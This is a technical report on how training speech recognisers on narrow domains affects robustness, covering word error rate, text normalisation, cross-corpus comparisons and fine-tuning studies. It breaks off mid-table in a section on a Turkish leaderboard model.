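# Narrow training data and robustness in speech recognition: what specialising on one domain gains and costs

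## What is a narrow training domain, and how is a speech recogniser scored?

Automatic speech recognition, used in dictation software, voice assistants and live captions, converts spoken language into written text. Nearly every current recogniser is a neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts, so the choice of recordings matters a great deal. A domain is a kind of speech, defined by its recording conditions, speaking style, speakers, vocabulary and transcription habits. A training domain is narrow when most of the training speech is of one kind, such as people reading novels aloud in quiet rooms. A recogniser trained this way often scores very well on similar speech, but those scores don't show how well it will handle a telephone call or a noisy meeting.

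### From sound to text

Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, starts with the usual steps. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), it resamples all audio to 16,000 values per second, then measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with 100 columns for each second of sound. A neural network called the encoder converts the columns into a shorter sequence of numerical descriptions, or frames (50 per second in Whisper), and another component turns the frames into text.

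In training, the network receives a clip and assigns probabilities to possible transcripts. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the human transcript more probable, and repeats this many thousands of times over the whole collection. Training reinforces any pattern that helps the network predict the transcript, which includes regularities of English pronunciation and may include the hum of a particular microphone.

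A transcript does not mark which stretch of audio belongs to which word, and the main families of recogniser differ largely in how they handle this. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, compare sixteen models from four families:

- A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) gives every frame a label, either a piece of text or a "blank", then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. In an example from Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, the frame labels s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank collapse to "see". The model chooses each label from the audio alone, without regard to the labels it chose before.
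- A transducer also steps through the frames, but at each one it can emit several labels or none before a blank moves it on. A small added network feeds the labels emitted so far into the next choice. It need not wait for the end of the recording, which suits live captioning.
- An attention encoder-decoder, such as Whisper, writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token its decoder weighs the whole encoded clip together with the text it has already written.
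- A speech language model puts a large language model, already trained on text, in the decoder's place. A connecting network, the projector, converts the encoder's frames into the form that the language model takes as input. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen is one example.

Unlike the other models, CTC does not use its earlier output when predicting what comes next. *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a 2017 comparison, reports that transducers and attention models, which do use theirs, learn an implicit language model from the training transcripts. They learn which words tend to follow which, as well as what the words sound like. A narrow collection can therefore shape such a model through its wording as well as its acoustics.

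All four families are in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks recognisers. In March 2026, it listed 32 openly released models with attention decoders, 26 with CTC, 12 with large language models and 8 with transducers, counting some hybrids twice. The best CTC model ranked 34th for accuracy in English, but it transcribed 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for the most accurate model overall.

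Most teams now build a recogniser from a base model that has gone through pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data. Whisper's pretraining used 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts. Another approach, which wav2vec 2.0 made popular, uses audio without transcripts. The network learns to identify hidden stretches of the signal from the audio around them, but it cannot transcribe until someone trains it further on audio with transcripts.

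Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a hospital's dictations. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, with r much smaller than d or k. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 1,024 and r is 16, W holds 1,048,576 numbers, while B and A together hold 32,768, about 3% as many.

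*Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) notes that developers of speech language models often freeze the language model and train only such light additions. Other parts of the system may still be fully retrained, so readers cannot tell from the word "LoRA" in a model's description how much of the model changed. In *Encoder Awakening via Adapters*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a standard recipe for Canary-Qwen that applies LoRA to the language model while retraining all 810 million weights of the encoder.

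### Counting errors

The usual score is word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the recogniser's output with a human reference transcript, using as few corrections as possible, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the deleted words, I the inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. Lower is better.

One reference transcript in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook readings, is "a man said to the universe sir I exist". If a recogniser returns "a man said to universe sir I exit now", it has deleted "the", substituted "exit" for "exist" and inserted "now". Three errors in nine words give a word error rate (WER) of 33.3%. WER weights each error equally, although losing "the" hardly matters and "exit" changes the meaning of the sentence.

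Researchers report changes in WER either in percentage points or as a relative reduction, which is the change divided by the starting value. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Canary-Qwen on recordings of children and lowered its WER on held-out recordings from 16.30% to 10.95%. That is a drop of 5.35 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 33% (5.35 / 16.30). Radford and colleagues report that the best published WER on LibriSpeech's easier test set fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% some years later, a drop of only 3.9 points but a relative reduction of 74%. The fine-tuning on children's speech removed more errors per hundred words, although the LibriSpeech improvement removed a larger share of the initial errors. When WER is already low, a small absolute change produces a large relative reduction. Going from 2.0% to 1.5% is a 25% relative reduction, but it means only one fewer error per 200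 words.

WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words actually spoken, while a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If the reference is "yes" and the output is "yes yes yes yes", the WER is 300%. A model can therefore recognise most of the speech and still have a very high WER. Zeyer and colleagues found an example when they ran OWLS-1B, an attention encoder-decoder, on a set of spontaneous English conversation. Its output matched 85.7% of the reference words, close to the 88.1% of Whisper's large-v3 model, but its WER was 208.0%, compared with Whisper's 15.3%. Missed or wrong words can account for only about 14 of those 208 points, so the rest must be insertions, nearly two for every word spoken.

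Formatting differences can also inflate the WER. The LibriSpeech transcript above is in capitals without punctuation. If the recogniser got every word right but used normal capitalisation and punctuation, with a comma after "universe" and quotation marks around the man's speech, a strict comparison would match only "A" and "I" and count seven errors out of nine, a WER of 77.8%. To prevent this, researchers first pass both texts through a text normaliser, a set of rules that removes differences in spelling, case and punctuation. Srivastav and colleagues use one that also turns "zero" into "0" and drops fillers such as "um".

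Radford and colleagues found that their normaliser cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of one quirk, such as references that put a space inside contractions. They also warned that the normaliser might favour Whisper's style, because they had developed it by looking at Whisper's output. WERs from two publications are comparable only if both used the same or nearly the same normaliser.

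### What a domain consists of

The word "domain" bundles together several properties of speech, and a recogniser can be at home with some of them and lost with others.

The channel is everything between the speaker's mouth and the stored file, including the microphone, its distance, the room, the telephone line and compression. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) contrasts LibriSpeech, stored at 16,000 samples per second, with Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations stored at 8,000. The lower rate discards all sound above 4,000 hertz, including much of what distinguishes "s" from "f".

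Noise is any sound in a recording other than the speech. Engineers express its level relative to the speech as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the speech power divided by the noise power. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger.

Speaking style ranges from reading aloud to unplanned talk, in which people hesitate, repeat themselves and abandon sentences halfway. It also includes accent, dialect and the speaker's age. Vocabulary includes drug names, place names and trade jargon. Utterance length matters too. Whisper works on 30-second segments, and Srivastav and colleagues keep a separate ranking for longer recordings because models split them up in different ways.

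The last ingredient is the set of conventions that transcribers follow. Some write down every "um", some tidy the grammar, and some write "20" where others write "twenty". A recogniser learns these habits too. Early Whisper models tended to add names for the people speaking, almost always the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues traced this to the many internet transcripts that label each speaker, and removed it with brief fine-tuning on transcripts without such labels.

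Real collections differ in several of these properties at once, so it is hard to tell which one causes a recogniser's errors. Before any fine-tuning, Canary-Qwen had a WER of 16.30% on one set of children's speech that Shi and colleagues tested and 8.96% on another. The harder set holds spontaneous answers to open-ended questions from children aged 4 to 15, with the hesitations transcribed. In the easier one, pupils aged 8 to 10 talk with a virtual tutor. The gap suggests that "children's speech" is too broad to treat as a single domain. Age, task and transcription could each explain part of it, and the two overall WERs are not enough to separate their effects.

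Four public corpora recur throughout the research literature, and each leaves out a good deal.

- LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings by volunteers. It has no conversation and no telephone audio, and its transcripts carry no punctuation.
- Common Voice consists of sentences that volunteers read from a screen and other volunteers approve by vote, as Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, explain. It covers far more voices, accents and home microphones than LibriSpeech, but this collection method yields no spontaneous speech.
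- FLEURS, which Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FLEURS*, introduced, has speakers of 102 languages reading translated Wikipedia sentences, about 12 hours per language. Some of the rooms were noisy. It lacks conversation and any clip longer than 30 seconds.
- VoxPopuli draws on speeches in the European Parliament, with about 1,800 transcribed hours in 16 languages. It leaves out private and casual talk, and Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021), in *VoxPopuli*, cut the speeches into pieces of at most 20 seconds.

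Two of these have a further bias because their compilers used a recogniser to sort or filter the speech. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, LibriSpeech's compilers ran an older recogniser over the corpus, ranked the speakers by its WER and split them near the middle into "clean" and "other" portions. "Clean" therefore means easy for that recogniser, not measured to be low in noise. The card adds that the clean training portions lean towards US accents. The VoxPopuli team discarded every segment whose official transcript differed from a recogniser's output by more than 20% of characters. This removed faulty transcripts, but probably also some accurate ones where the speech was too hard for the recogniser.

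Researchers disagree even about basic labels. Conneau and colleagues class VoxPopuli as spontaneous speech, but Srivastav and colleagues class it as oratory. Oratory is the safer label for anyone testing how a model copes with unplanned speech, because a good score on VoxPopuli may not carry over to conversation.

### Over-indexing and overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training recordings so closely that it does worse on new recordings from the same source. The standard protection is to hold some recordings back and monitor the error on them. Shi and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned Canary-Qwen, keeping whichever version did best on held-back development data. For the simpler methods they compared, that version usually appeared within the first few passes through the training set, and further training often led to overfitting.

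This protection does not catch over-indexing, which is a different fault. A team over-indexes when it weights training, or the choice between finished models, so heavily towards one domain that results there stop predicting results elsewhere. An over-indexed model fails on recordings from other sources but does well on new recordings from its own source, because those share the microphones, manner of speaking and transcription habits it has learned to rely on.

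Radford and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Fine-tuning a vision model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there by 9.2%, but its average accuracy on seven other collections of natural images showing the same kinds of object did not improve. The model also did better on ImageNet pictures it had not trained on, so it had learned something specific to ImageNet rather than overfitting to its training pictures.

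Testing for over-indexing therefore depends on where the test recordings come from. A same-source test set contains held-out recordings from a collection that also supplied training data. An independent test set contains recordings collected separately from every source used to train or select the model. New speakers alone do not make a test independent. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained on interviews with speakers of African American Language from some places and tested on interviews from others, with no speaker in common. This is stricter than a random split, but it is still a same-source test because all the interviews belong to one corpus. Independent tests also let researchers measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on other test sets beyond what its accuracy on the reference test would predict.

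A specialised model may beat its base model on the speech it specialises in because it has become a better recogniser everywhere, but there are three less encouraging explanations. The WERs in this table are invented. The "as scored" column also counts formatting differences that the normaliser missed, while the other two columns count only words that a careful listener would call wrong.

| Model (all figures invented) | Own domain, as scored | Own domain, wrong words only | Other speech, wrong words only |
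|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| Gain that does not transfer | 7% | 4% | 20% |
| Gain paid for elsewhere | 7% | 4% | 26% |
| Gain in score only | 7% | 7% | 20% |

All three specialised models would be announced with the same result, a 30% relative reduction in WER. A gain that does not transfer improves recognition in the specialised domain without making it worse for anyone else. A gain with losses elsewhere helps the same users, but the model recognises every other kind of speech less accurately than the base model did. This report calls such losses acoustic narrowing when fine-tuning causes them. With a gain in score only, the model has learned to format its output like the reference transcripts, but it gets as many words wrong as before. This is the simplest form of benchmark optimisation, a rise in a test score that comes from peculiarities of the test.

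The outcomes can also occur together. Two points of a model's three-point improvement might come from formatting and one from better recognition, while the model gets worse on telephone calls. An evaluator needs both of the right-hand columns to tell the outcomes apart, and published results often contain only the first.

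## How well do recognisers trained on one clean corpus handle other speech?

A recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech can have a word error rate (WER) as low as 2.5% on new audiobook recordings, but on other kinds of speech its WER can range from about 8% to nearly 70%. Part of that rise comes from the recordings themselves, because a dinner party recorded from across the room is hard for every recogniser. It is fairer to compare the narrow model with a broadly trained one on the same recordings, where the narrow model often makes about twice as many errors. The best-known measurements date from 2020 and 2022, and few teams would now build most of the recognisers they covered, but work from 2025 has found large gaps in newer designs too.

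### Five corpora, one network design

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, trained the same design of CTC model, with 270 million weights, separately on five English corpora. The work first appeared in 2020. The smallest corpus held 81.5 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal (WSJ). The others were TED-LIUM (452 hours of TED talks), Common Voice (693 hours), LibriSpeech (960 hours) and a combination of Switchboard and Fisher (2,300 hours of telephone conversation). A further "joint" model trained on all five together, about 4,500 hours. The team then tested every model on every corpus. These are some of the WERs, in per cent, without the help of a separate language model:

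| Trained on | WSJ | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Common Voice | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 46.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 27.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 28.6 | 6.9 |
| All five (joint) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

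The LibriSpeech model made ten times as many errors on telephone calls as on clean audiobooks. The calls could be transcribed more accurately, since the telephone model had a WER of 6.9% on them and the joint model 5.8%.

The joint model also beat each single-corpus model on that model's own test set, so training on LibriSpeech alone gained nothing even on LibriSpeech. But the joint model had almost five times as much data as the LibriSpeech model, so its advantage can't be attributed to variety alone.

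The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern either. The telephone model had more than twice as much data as the LibriSpeech model and did far worse on Common Voice. A small training set probably did hurt the WSJ model, which had an average error rate of 50.4% over the five corpora. The WSJ test is easy, and the four models trained on other corpora all had error rates between 7.9% and 9.9% on it, including the Common Voice model, which did very badly on talks and telephone calls.

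The Facebook team also had a private collection of public social media videos, with test sets labelled clean, noisy and extreme. The LibriSpeech model's WERs on these were 28.5%, 37.6% and 50.3%, against 16.0%, 22.4% and 32.9% for the joint model. A model trained on 5,000 hours of the videos did best, at 14.6%, 19.1% and 27.9%. Fine-tuning the joint model on a single hour of video brought it roughly level with the 5,000-hour model, so domain data helped here, but little of it was needed.

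Some of the LibriSpeech model's errors came from poor modelling of which words tend to go together. Adding a language model built from the video transcripts lowered its WER on the clean videos from 28.5% to 21.5%. A language model built from general web text lowered it almost as much, to 21.7%, so the LibriSpeech model mostly lacked information about ordinary English rather than the videos' vocabulary. The video-trained model had a WER of 12.3% with a language model added, so most of the gap between the two models remained.

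### Adding noise and echo to the training data

Likhomanenko and colleagues next fine-tuned the joint model on altered copies of its training data. Each recording had a 40% chance of being mixed with background sounds, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 40 dB, and a 20% chance of being given the echo of a real or simulated room.

The clearest benefit came on CHiME-6, which contains conversations recorded by distant microphones in homes. The joint model's WER there fell from 56.9% to 51.7%, close to the 51.3% of the official baseline system, which was trained on CHiME-6. The LibriSpeech model's WER was 79.6%. On the noisy videos, the joint model improved only from 22.4% to 21.5%, and its average WER over the five public corpora rose slightly, from 6.6% to 6.8%. The team did not add noise or echo when training the single-corpus models, so the experiment doesn't show how much noisy copies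 of LibriSpeech would have helped a LibriSpeech model.

### Do public benchmarks predict errors on real recordings?

Likhomanenko and colleagues concluded that no single public test set is enough, but that average WER over a large enough group of them is a good proxy for WER on real, noisy recordings. Their figures broadly support this. The two joint models have the lowest average WERs and, among models not trained on video, the lowest WERs on video. The WSJ and Common Voice models are worst on both.

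The average is less useful for choosing between models of similar quality. Of the five single-corpus models, the LibriSpeech model has the best public average, at 17.4%, against 20.0% for TED-LIUM and 20.6% for telephone speech. But its mean WER over the three video sets is 38.8%, worse than the TED-LIUM model's 33.4% and the telephone model's 35.8%. The public average includes the LibriSpeech model's own test set, which is very easy and lowers that model's average.

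The team also ran regressions to see which test set best predicted WER on the videos. TED-LIUM was the best predictor, accounting for 90% of the variation between models (r² = 0.9), and Common Voice the worst, accounting for 20%. A second regression, which used all the test sets at once and penalised unnecessary ones, gave clean LibriSpeech no weight. That regression included only six models, so its ranking of test sets is tentative, but it suggests that clean LibriSpeech, on which so many published comparisons rely, is a poor predictor of performance on everyday video.

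### Effective robustness

A recogniser that gets better at everything will also get better at unfamiliar speech, so a lower WER there does not by itself show that it is more robust. Effective robustness separates the two. It comes from research on images, where Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

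Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on a standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on a test set from a different source. The function β gives the accuracy on the second set that one would expect from a model with that accuracy on the first. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ordinary models, by fitting a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

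The constants a and b come from the regression. Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 90% on the first set will score 79% on the second. If the model scores 76% instead, its effective robustness, ρ, is −3 percentage points, even if no other model has reached 76%. An ordinary model lies on the line, so its ρ is about zero.

A training method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model trained with the new method and f is the same model trained without it. A useful method should raise ρ and have a positive τ.

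WER can exceed 100%, which would make "accuracy" negative and leave its logit undefined, so speech recognition needs an adjusted measure. *Whisper-LM* (2025) replaces accuracy with the relative reduction in errors compared with a reference system. The Whisper team mainly plotted WER on LibriSpeech against average WER on other datasets, then examined two models with matching LibriSpeech scores.

### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 at the same LibriSpeech score

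In that 2022 comparison, Radford and colleagues tested a large wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech against Whisper large-v2. Both had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech. Whisper's evaluation was zero-shot, meaning it had not trained on the training portion of any corpus in the test.

| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
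| LibriSpeech clean | audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| LibriSpeech other | harder audiobooks | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| WSJ | read news | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Artie | read sentences | 24.5 | 6.2 | 74.7 |
| Common Voice | read sentences | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| FLEURS (English) | read sentences | 14.6 | 4.4 | 69.9 |
| TED-LIUM | talks | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | parliamentary speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 | 59.2 |
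| CORAAL | interviews in African American Language | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54.5 |
| Switchboard | telephone calls | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| CallHome | telephone calls | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49.4 |
| AMI, headset | meetings | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3 |
| AMI, distant microphone | meetings | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| CHiME-6 | conversation at home | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2 |

Leaving out clean LibriSpeech, the wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The mean of the relative reductions is 55.2%.

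The largest relative differences are on read sentences, the speech in the table closest in style to LibriSpeech. The Common Voice result suggests that a change of speakers and microphones can cause much of the loss of accuracy, even when people are still reading aloud. On the harder half of LibriSpeech, which shares a source with the wav2vec 2.0 model's training data, Whisper's advantage shrinks to one point. Tests on the two LibriSpeech sets alone would have made the models look nearly equal.

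Part of the wav2vec 2.0 model's increase in WER is due to difficult recordings, since Whisper's WER also rises, from 2.7% on audiobooks to 36.4% on distant microphones. Narrow training would therefore account for at most the difference between the two models on each set.

Radford and colleagues also compared the models with a human transcriber. LibriSpeech-trained models that matched or beat the transcriber on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as the transcriber on the other sets. The best Whisper models came close to the transcriber's performance on both LibriSpeech and the other sets. The comparison is a rough guide because it used only one transcriber.

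### What else differed between the two models

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in more than the variety of their training data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the 55.2% is due to each possible cause.

The most obvious difference is volume, since Whisper had about 700 times as much transcribed audio as LibriSpeech holds. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on smaller samples of the same internet collection, its average WER over 12 English test sets was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 9.9% with the full collection. Varied audio did not produce a good recogniser when there was too little of it. But most of the improvement came by 13,621 hours, and the last 12.5-fold increase in data lowered WER by only one point, from 10.9% to 9.9%.

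Model size is a weaker explanation. Whisper large-v2 has 1.55 billion weights, several times as many as the wav2vec 2.0 model, but the smallest Whisper model has only 39 million. That small model did worse than the specialised models on clean LibriSpeech, with a WER of 6.7%, but roughly matched the best of them on the other test sets.

Whisper's decoder also contains an implicit language model, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 model, a CTC model pretrained without transcripts, had no language model in this test. Given how much a language model helped the LibriSpeech model on Facebook's videos, some of Whisper's advantage could come from this implicit one. Radford and colleagues suspected that the decoder contributed, but said it was unclear how much of the benefit came from it and how much from the encoder.

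The Whisper team's text normaliser could also favour their own model, so they checked it against an independent one. On most sets the choice made little difference to the comparison, but on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard it favoured Whisper, for instance by treating "you're" and "you are" as the same. The reductions of about 50% on those three sets are therefore probably too high. The larger reductions on Artie, Common Voice and CHiME-6 don't have this problem.

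Two studies from 2025 hold more of these factors constant. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) trained 244-million-weight models with Whisper's architecture on either a mixture of academic corpora or filtered web audio. The models processed the same number of hours of audio in training. They were compared on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, the two test sets that did not overlap with the academic mixture. The web-trained models had lower WERs on both, and did better than expected from their LibriSpeech scores.

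That is good evidence that the source of the data matters when architecture, size, objective and hours are fixed. The academic mixture was fairly broad, so the contrast is milder than it would be between web audio and LibriSpeech alone. In the longer runs, the academic model also went through the same recordings up to four times, while the web-audio model kept receiving new ones.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, trained a small Whisper architecture on LibriSpeech alone. Its WER was 56.6% on accented English and 14.9% on clean LibriSpeech, against 22.0% and 5.9% for OpenAI's version, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. The LibriSpeech-only model made about two and a half times as many errors on both test sets. This suggests that the model was poor in general rather than specialised,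 so its high WER on accented English doesn't clearly show harm from narrow data.

Once longer training with altered pitch, loudness and vowels had made the LibriSpeech-only model reasonably good at audiobooks, its disadvantage against OpenAI's model became larger on accented speech than on audiobooks. Its error rate was 8.6% on clean LibriSpeech, 1.4 times that of OpenAI's model, and 40.3% on accented speech, 1.8 times that of OpenAI's model.

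### Recognition under rising noise

Corpora differ in many ways at once, whereas adding noise to a fixed set of recordings changes only the background sound and keeps the speakers and words the same. Radford and colleagues added either white noise (a steady hiss) or the sound of a crowded pub to clean LibriSpeech recordings. They compared Whisper with 14 models that had LibriSpeech in their training data, 12 pretrained or fine-tuned on it and two trained on a mixture of corpora.

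Many of the 14 models beat Whisper when there was very little noise (an SNR of 40 dB), but Whisper did better than all of them once pub noise brought the SNR below 10 dB. The models' ranking on quiet audiobooks therefore did not predict their ranking in pub noise, even with the same people reading the same books. The two mixture-trained models were the best in quiet conditions but also fell behind Whisper below 10 dB, so training on several corpora did not guarantee resistance to noise. The next-best model in quiet had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech only, and its WER rose especially fast as the noise increased.

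A small earlier experiment varied the noise in both training and testing. In *Does Speech enhancement of publicly available data help build robust Speech Recognition*, Ghai, Ramanan and Mueller (2020) used DeepSpeech, an older neural recogniser, and about 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The clean-trained model did well on clean speech and poorly on noisy speech. Training on noisy audio alone gave a WER of 42% on noisy speech and 36% on clean. Training on both kinds gave 33% on noisy speech and 24% on clean, and beat training on either kind alone in both tests. If the mixed set included both versions of each recording, it also held twice as much audio, which could explain part of the gain. With WERs this high, the result applies more to weak recognisers trained on little data than to current ones.

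Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, examined how well accuracy on clean speech predicts accuracy on noisy speech. They trained 40 small networks, of five designs, to identify single spoken commands such as "yes" or a digit. For networks trained on clean speech, clean accuracy accounted for 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy (R² = 0.71), compared with more than 87% for networks trained with noise. Clean scores were therefore a less reliable guide for clean-trained networks, though still informative, and the link was tighter among the thirty best networks than among the weak ones.

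In that study, the best clean-trained network got 13.2% of noisy commands wrong, and the best noise-trained one got 4.8% wrong. But noise training raised the error rate from 2.8% to 5.4% on commands from Common Voice, which had new speakers and no added noise. Combining noise training with features from HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech without transcripts, lowered the Common Voice error rate to 2.0%. These error rates are for choosing among a few dozen commands and may not carry over to full transcription.

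Newer recognisers trained without noise still fail at high noise levels. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) tested four of them on a standard set of recorded talks. The best, USR 2.0, had a word error rate (WER) of 5.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, 13.4% at 5 dB and 44.0% at 0 dB. The comparison included no noise-trained model, so some of that rise may come from the difficulty of recognising speech through noise of equal power.

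### When the home score is too good

A large gap between corpora can also arise because a recogniser's error rate on its own corpus is misleadingly low. Agarwal and Zesch (2020), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, trained DeepSpeech on three German corpora. TUDA-De has 184 hours of speech but only 7 hours of distinct material, partly because five microphones recorded each sentence. Common Voice has thousands of speakers, but many of them read the same sentences. M-AILABS consists mostly of audiobooks read by about five people.

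With a random split into training and test recordings, the TUDA-De model had a WER of 14.9% on its own test set and almost 80% on each of the other two corpora. Agarwal and Zesch then split the corpus again so that no sentence appeared in both parts, and the WER on its own test set rose to 66.9%. Most of the apparent gap between TUDA-De and other speech had therefore come from test sentences that were also in the training data. The Common Voice model's WER on its own corpus rose from 26.8% to 43.9%, which is no better than the same model's 43.7% on M-AILABS.

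M-AILABS had no repeated sentences, and its home WER barely changed, but WER rose from 17.8% to 72.1% when the test speakers were new, because the model had learned a handful of voices. In a separate test with the same sentences for both sexes, a model trained on men had a WER of 63.5% for men and 87.4% for women, and training on women reversed the gap. The recognisers were weak, and DeepSpeech is now of historical interest, but random splits would cause the same problem for a current model.

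### Recognisers built on large language models

A large language model inside a recogniser might help it cope with unfamiliar speech. SLAM-ASR, a simple version of this design, joins WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, to Vicuna-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and trains only the small projector between them. *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a plain CTC model built on the same encoder. The table gives WERs in per cent, and "Contact centre" is a private set of customer service calls.

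| Trained on | Model | LibriSpeech clean | Contact centre | CallHome | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | CTC | 2.6 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 26.2 |
| LibriSpeech | SLAM-ASR | 2.6 | 69.7 | over 100 | 51.5 |
| Contact centre | CTC | 17.1 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 44.1 |
| Contact centre | SLAM-ASR | 60.4 | 13.8 | over 100 | 67.7 |

The LibriSpeech rows show the 2022 pattern again in a newer system. Two models with identical scores on LibriSpeech differ by a factor of about two on other speech, and this time the one with the language model does worse. The contact-centre rows make choosing a model harder, because SLAM-ASR is the better model when tested only on the calls it was trained for.

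The WERs above 100% came mainly from inserted words, because the language model produced text unrelated to the audio. SLAM-ASR was also less robust on LibriSpeech itself. Background chatter at 20 dB raised SLAM-ASR's WER substantially but hardly affected the CTC model. Slowing the speech to half speed raised SLAM-ASR's WER to nearly 12%.

The plain CTC model also shows the gap. It and the largest web-trained model from Ngo and colleagues have almost the same error rates on LibriSpeech (2.6% and 2.7%), but on CallHome the CTC model's is 38.5% and the web-trained model's is 15.0%. Differences in test preparation and normalisation make the comparison approximate, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of more than twenty points.

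Kumar and colleagues removed much of SLAM-ASR's weakness by also adapting its language model with LoRA during training. The contact-centre model's WER fell from 60.4% to 22.5% on LibriSpeech and from 13.8% to 11.6% on contact-centre calls. It still trailed the CTC model by about five points on LibriSpeech, but its lead on the calls grew. Both versions were trained on the same 48 hours of calls, so the size of the loss on other speech does not depend only on how narrow the corpus is.

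## Does fine-tuning a broadly trained recogniser on one domain make it worse elsewhere?

Fine-tuning on one domain often makes a broadly trained recogniser worse on other speech, though the size of the loss varies widely and other speech sometimes improves too. Unlike a network trained only on LibriSpeech, Whisper has already learned to transcribe telephone calls, and fine-tuning it on one domain risks losing some of its existing abilities. In Turkish and Kazakh experiments from 2026, fine-tuned Whisper models made between about 2% and 60% more errors than the unmodified model on unfamiliar speech in the same language. In a Spanish experiment, full fine-tuning made Whisper useless on speech from outside the collections used for fine-tuning. In European Portuguese, however, fine-tuning lowered the error rate on four of five corpora that were not in the training data.

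The term "acoustic narrowing" comes from *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026). A fine-tuned model has narrowed only if it does worse than its base model on speech outside its domain, so a smaller improvement there than in its own domain does not count. The word "acoustic" is a little misleading, since podcasts differ from read sentences in topic and phrasing as well as in sound. Gündüz did not separate these differences and applies the term to the whole domain.

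### A Turkish leaderboard winner

Hugging Face hosts a community-run leaderboard for Turkish speech recognition. Developers submit model weights, and the maintainer runs every model with the same software and text normaliser, so nobody reports their own scores. The leaderboard uses three public test sets and two private ones.

Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo, a version of large-v3 with the decoder cut from 32 layers to 4, to do well on the leaderboard. The fine-tuning used LoRA on 997.2 hours of Turkish speech, chosen to resemble the public test sets. A single podcast collection supplied 53.7% of the hours. Most of the rest came from YouTube and Khan Academy lectures, and 56.8 hours came from the training portion of the leaderboard's Common Voice set. Gündüz then merged the LoRA matrices into the base weights, so users could not switch the adaptation off.

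The table gives WERs in per cent. The leaderboard has no Common Voice test result for the base.

| Test set | Speech | Fine-tuned model | Its base, turbo | Unmodified large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
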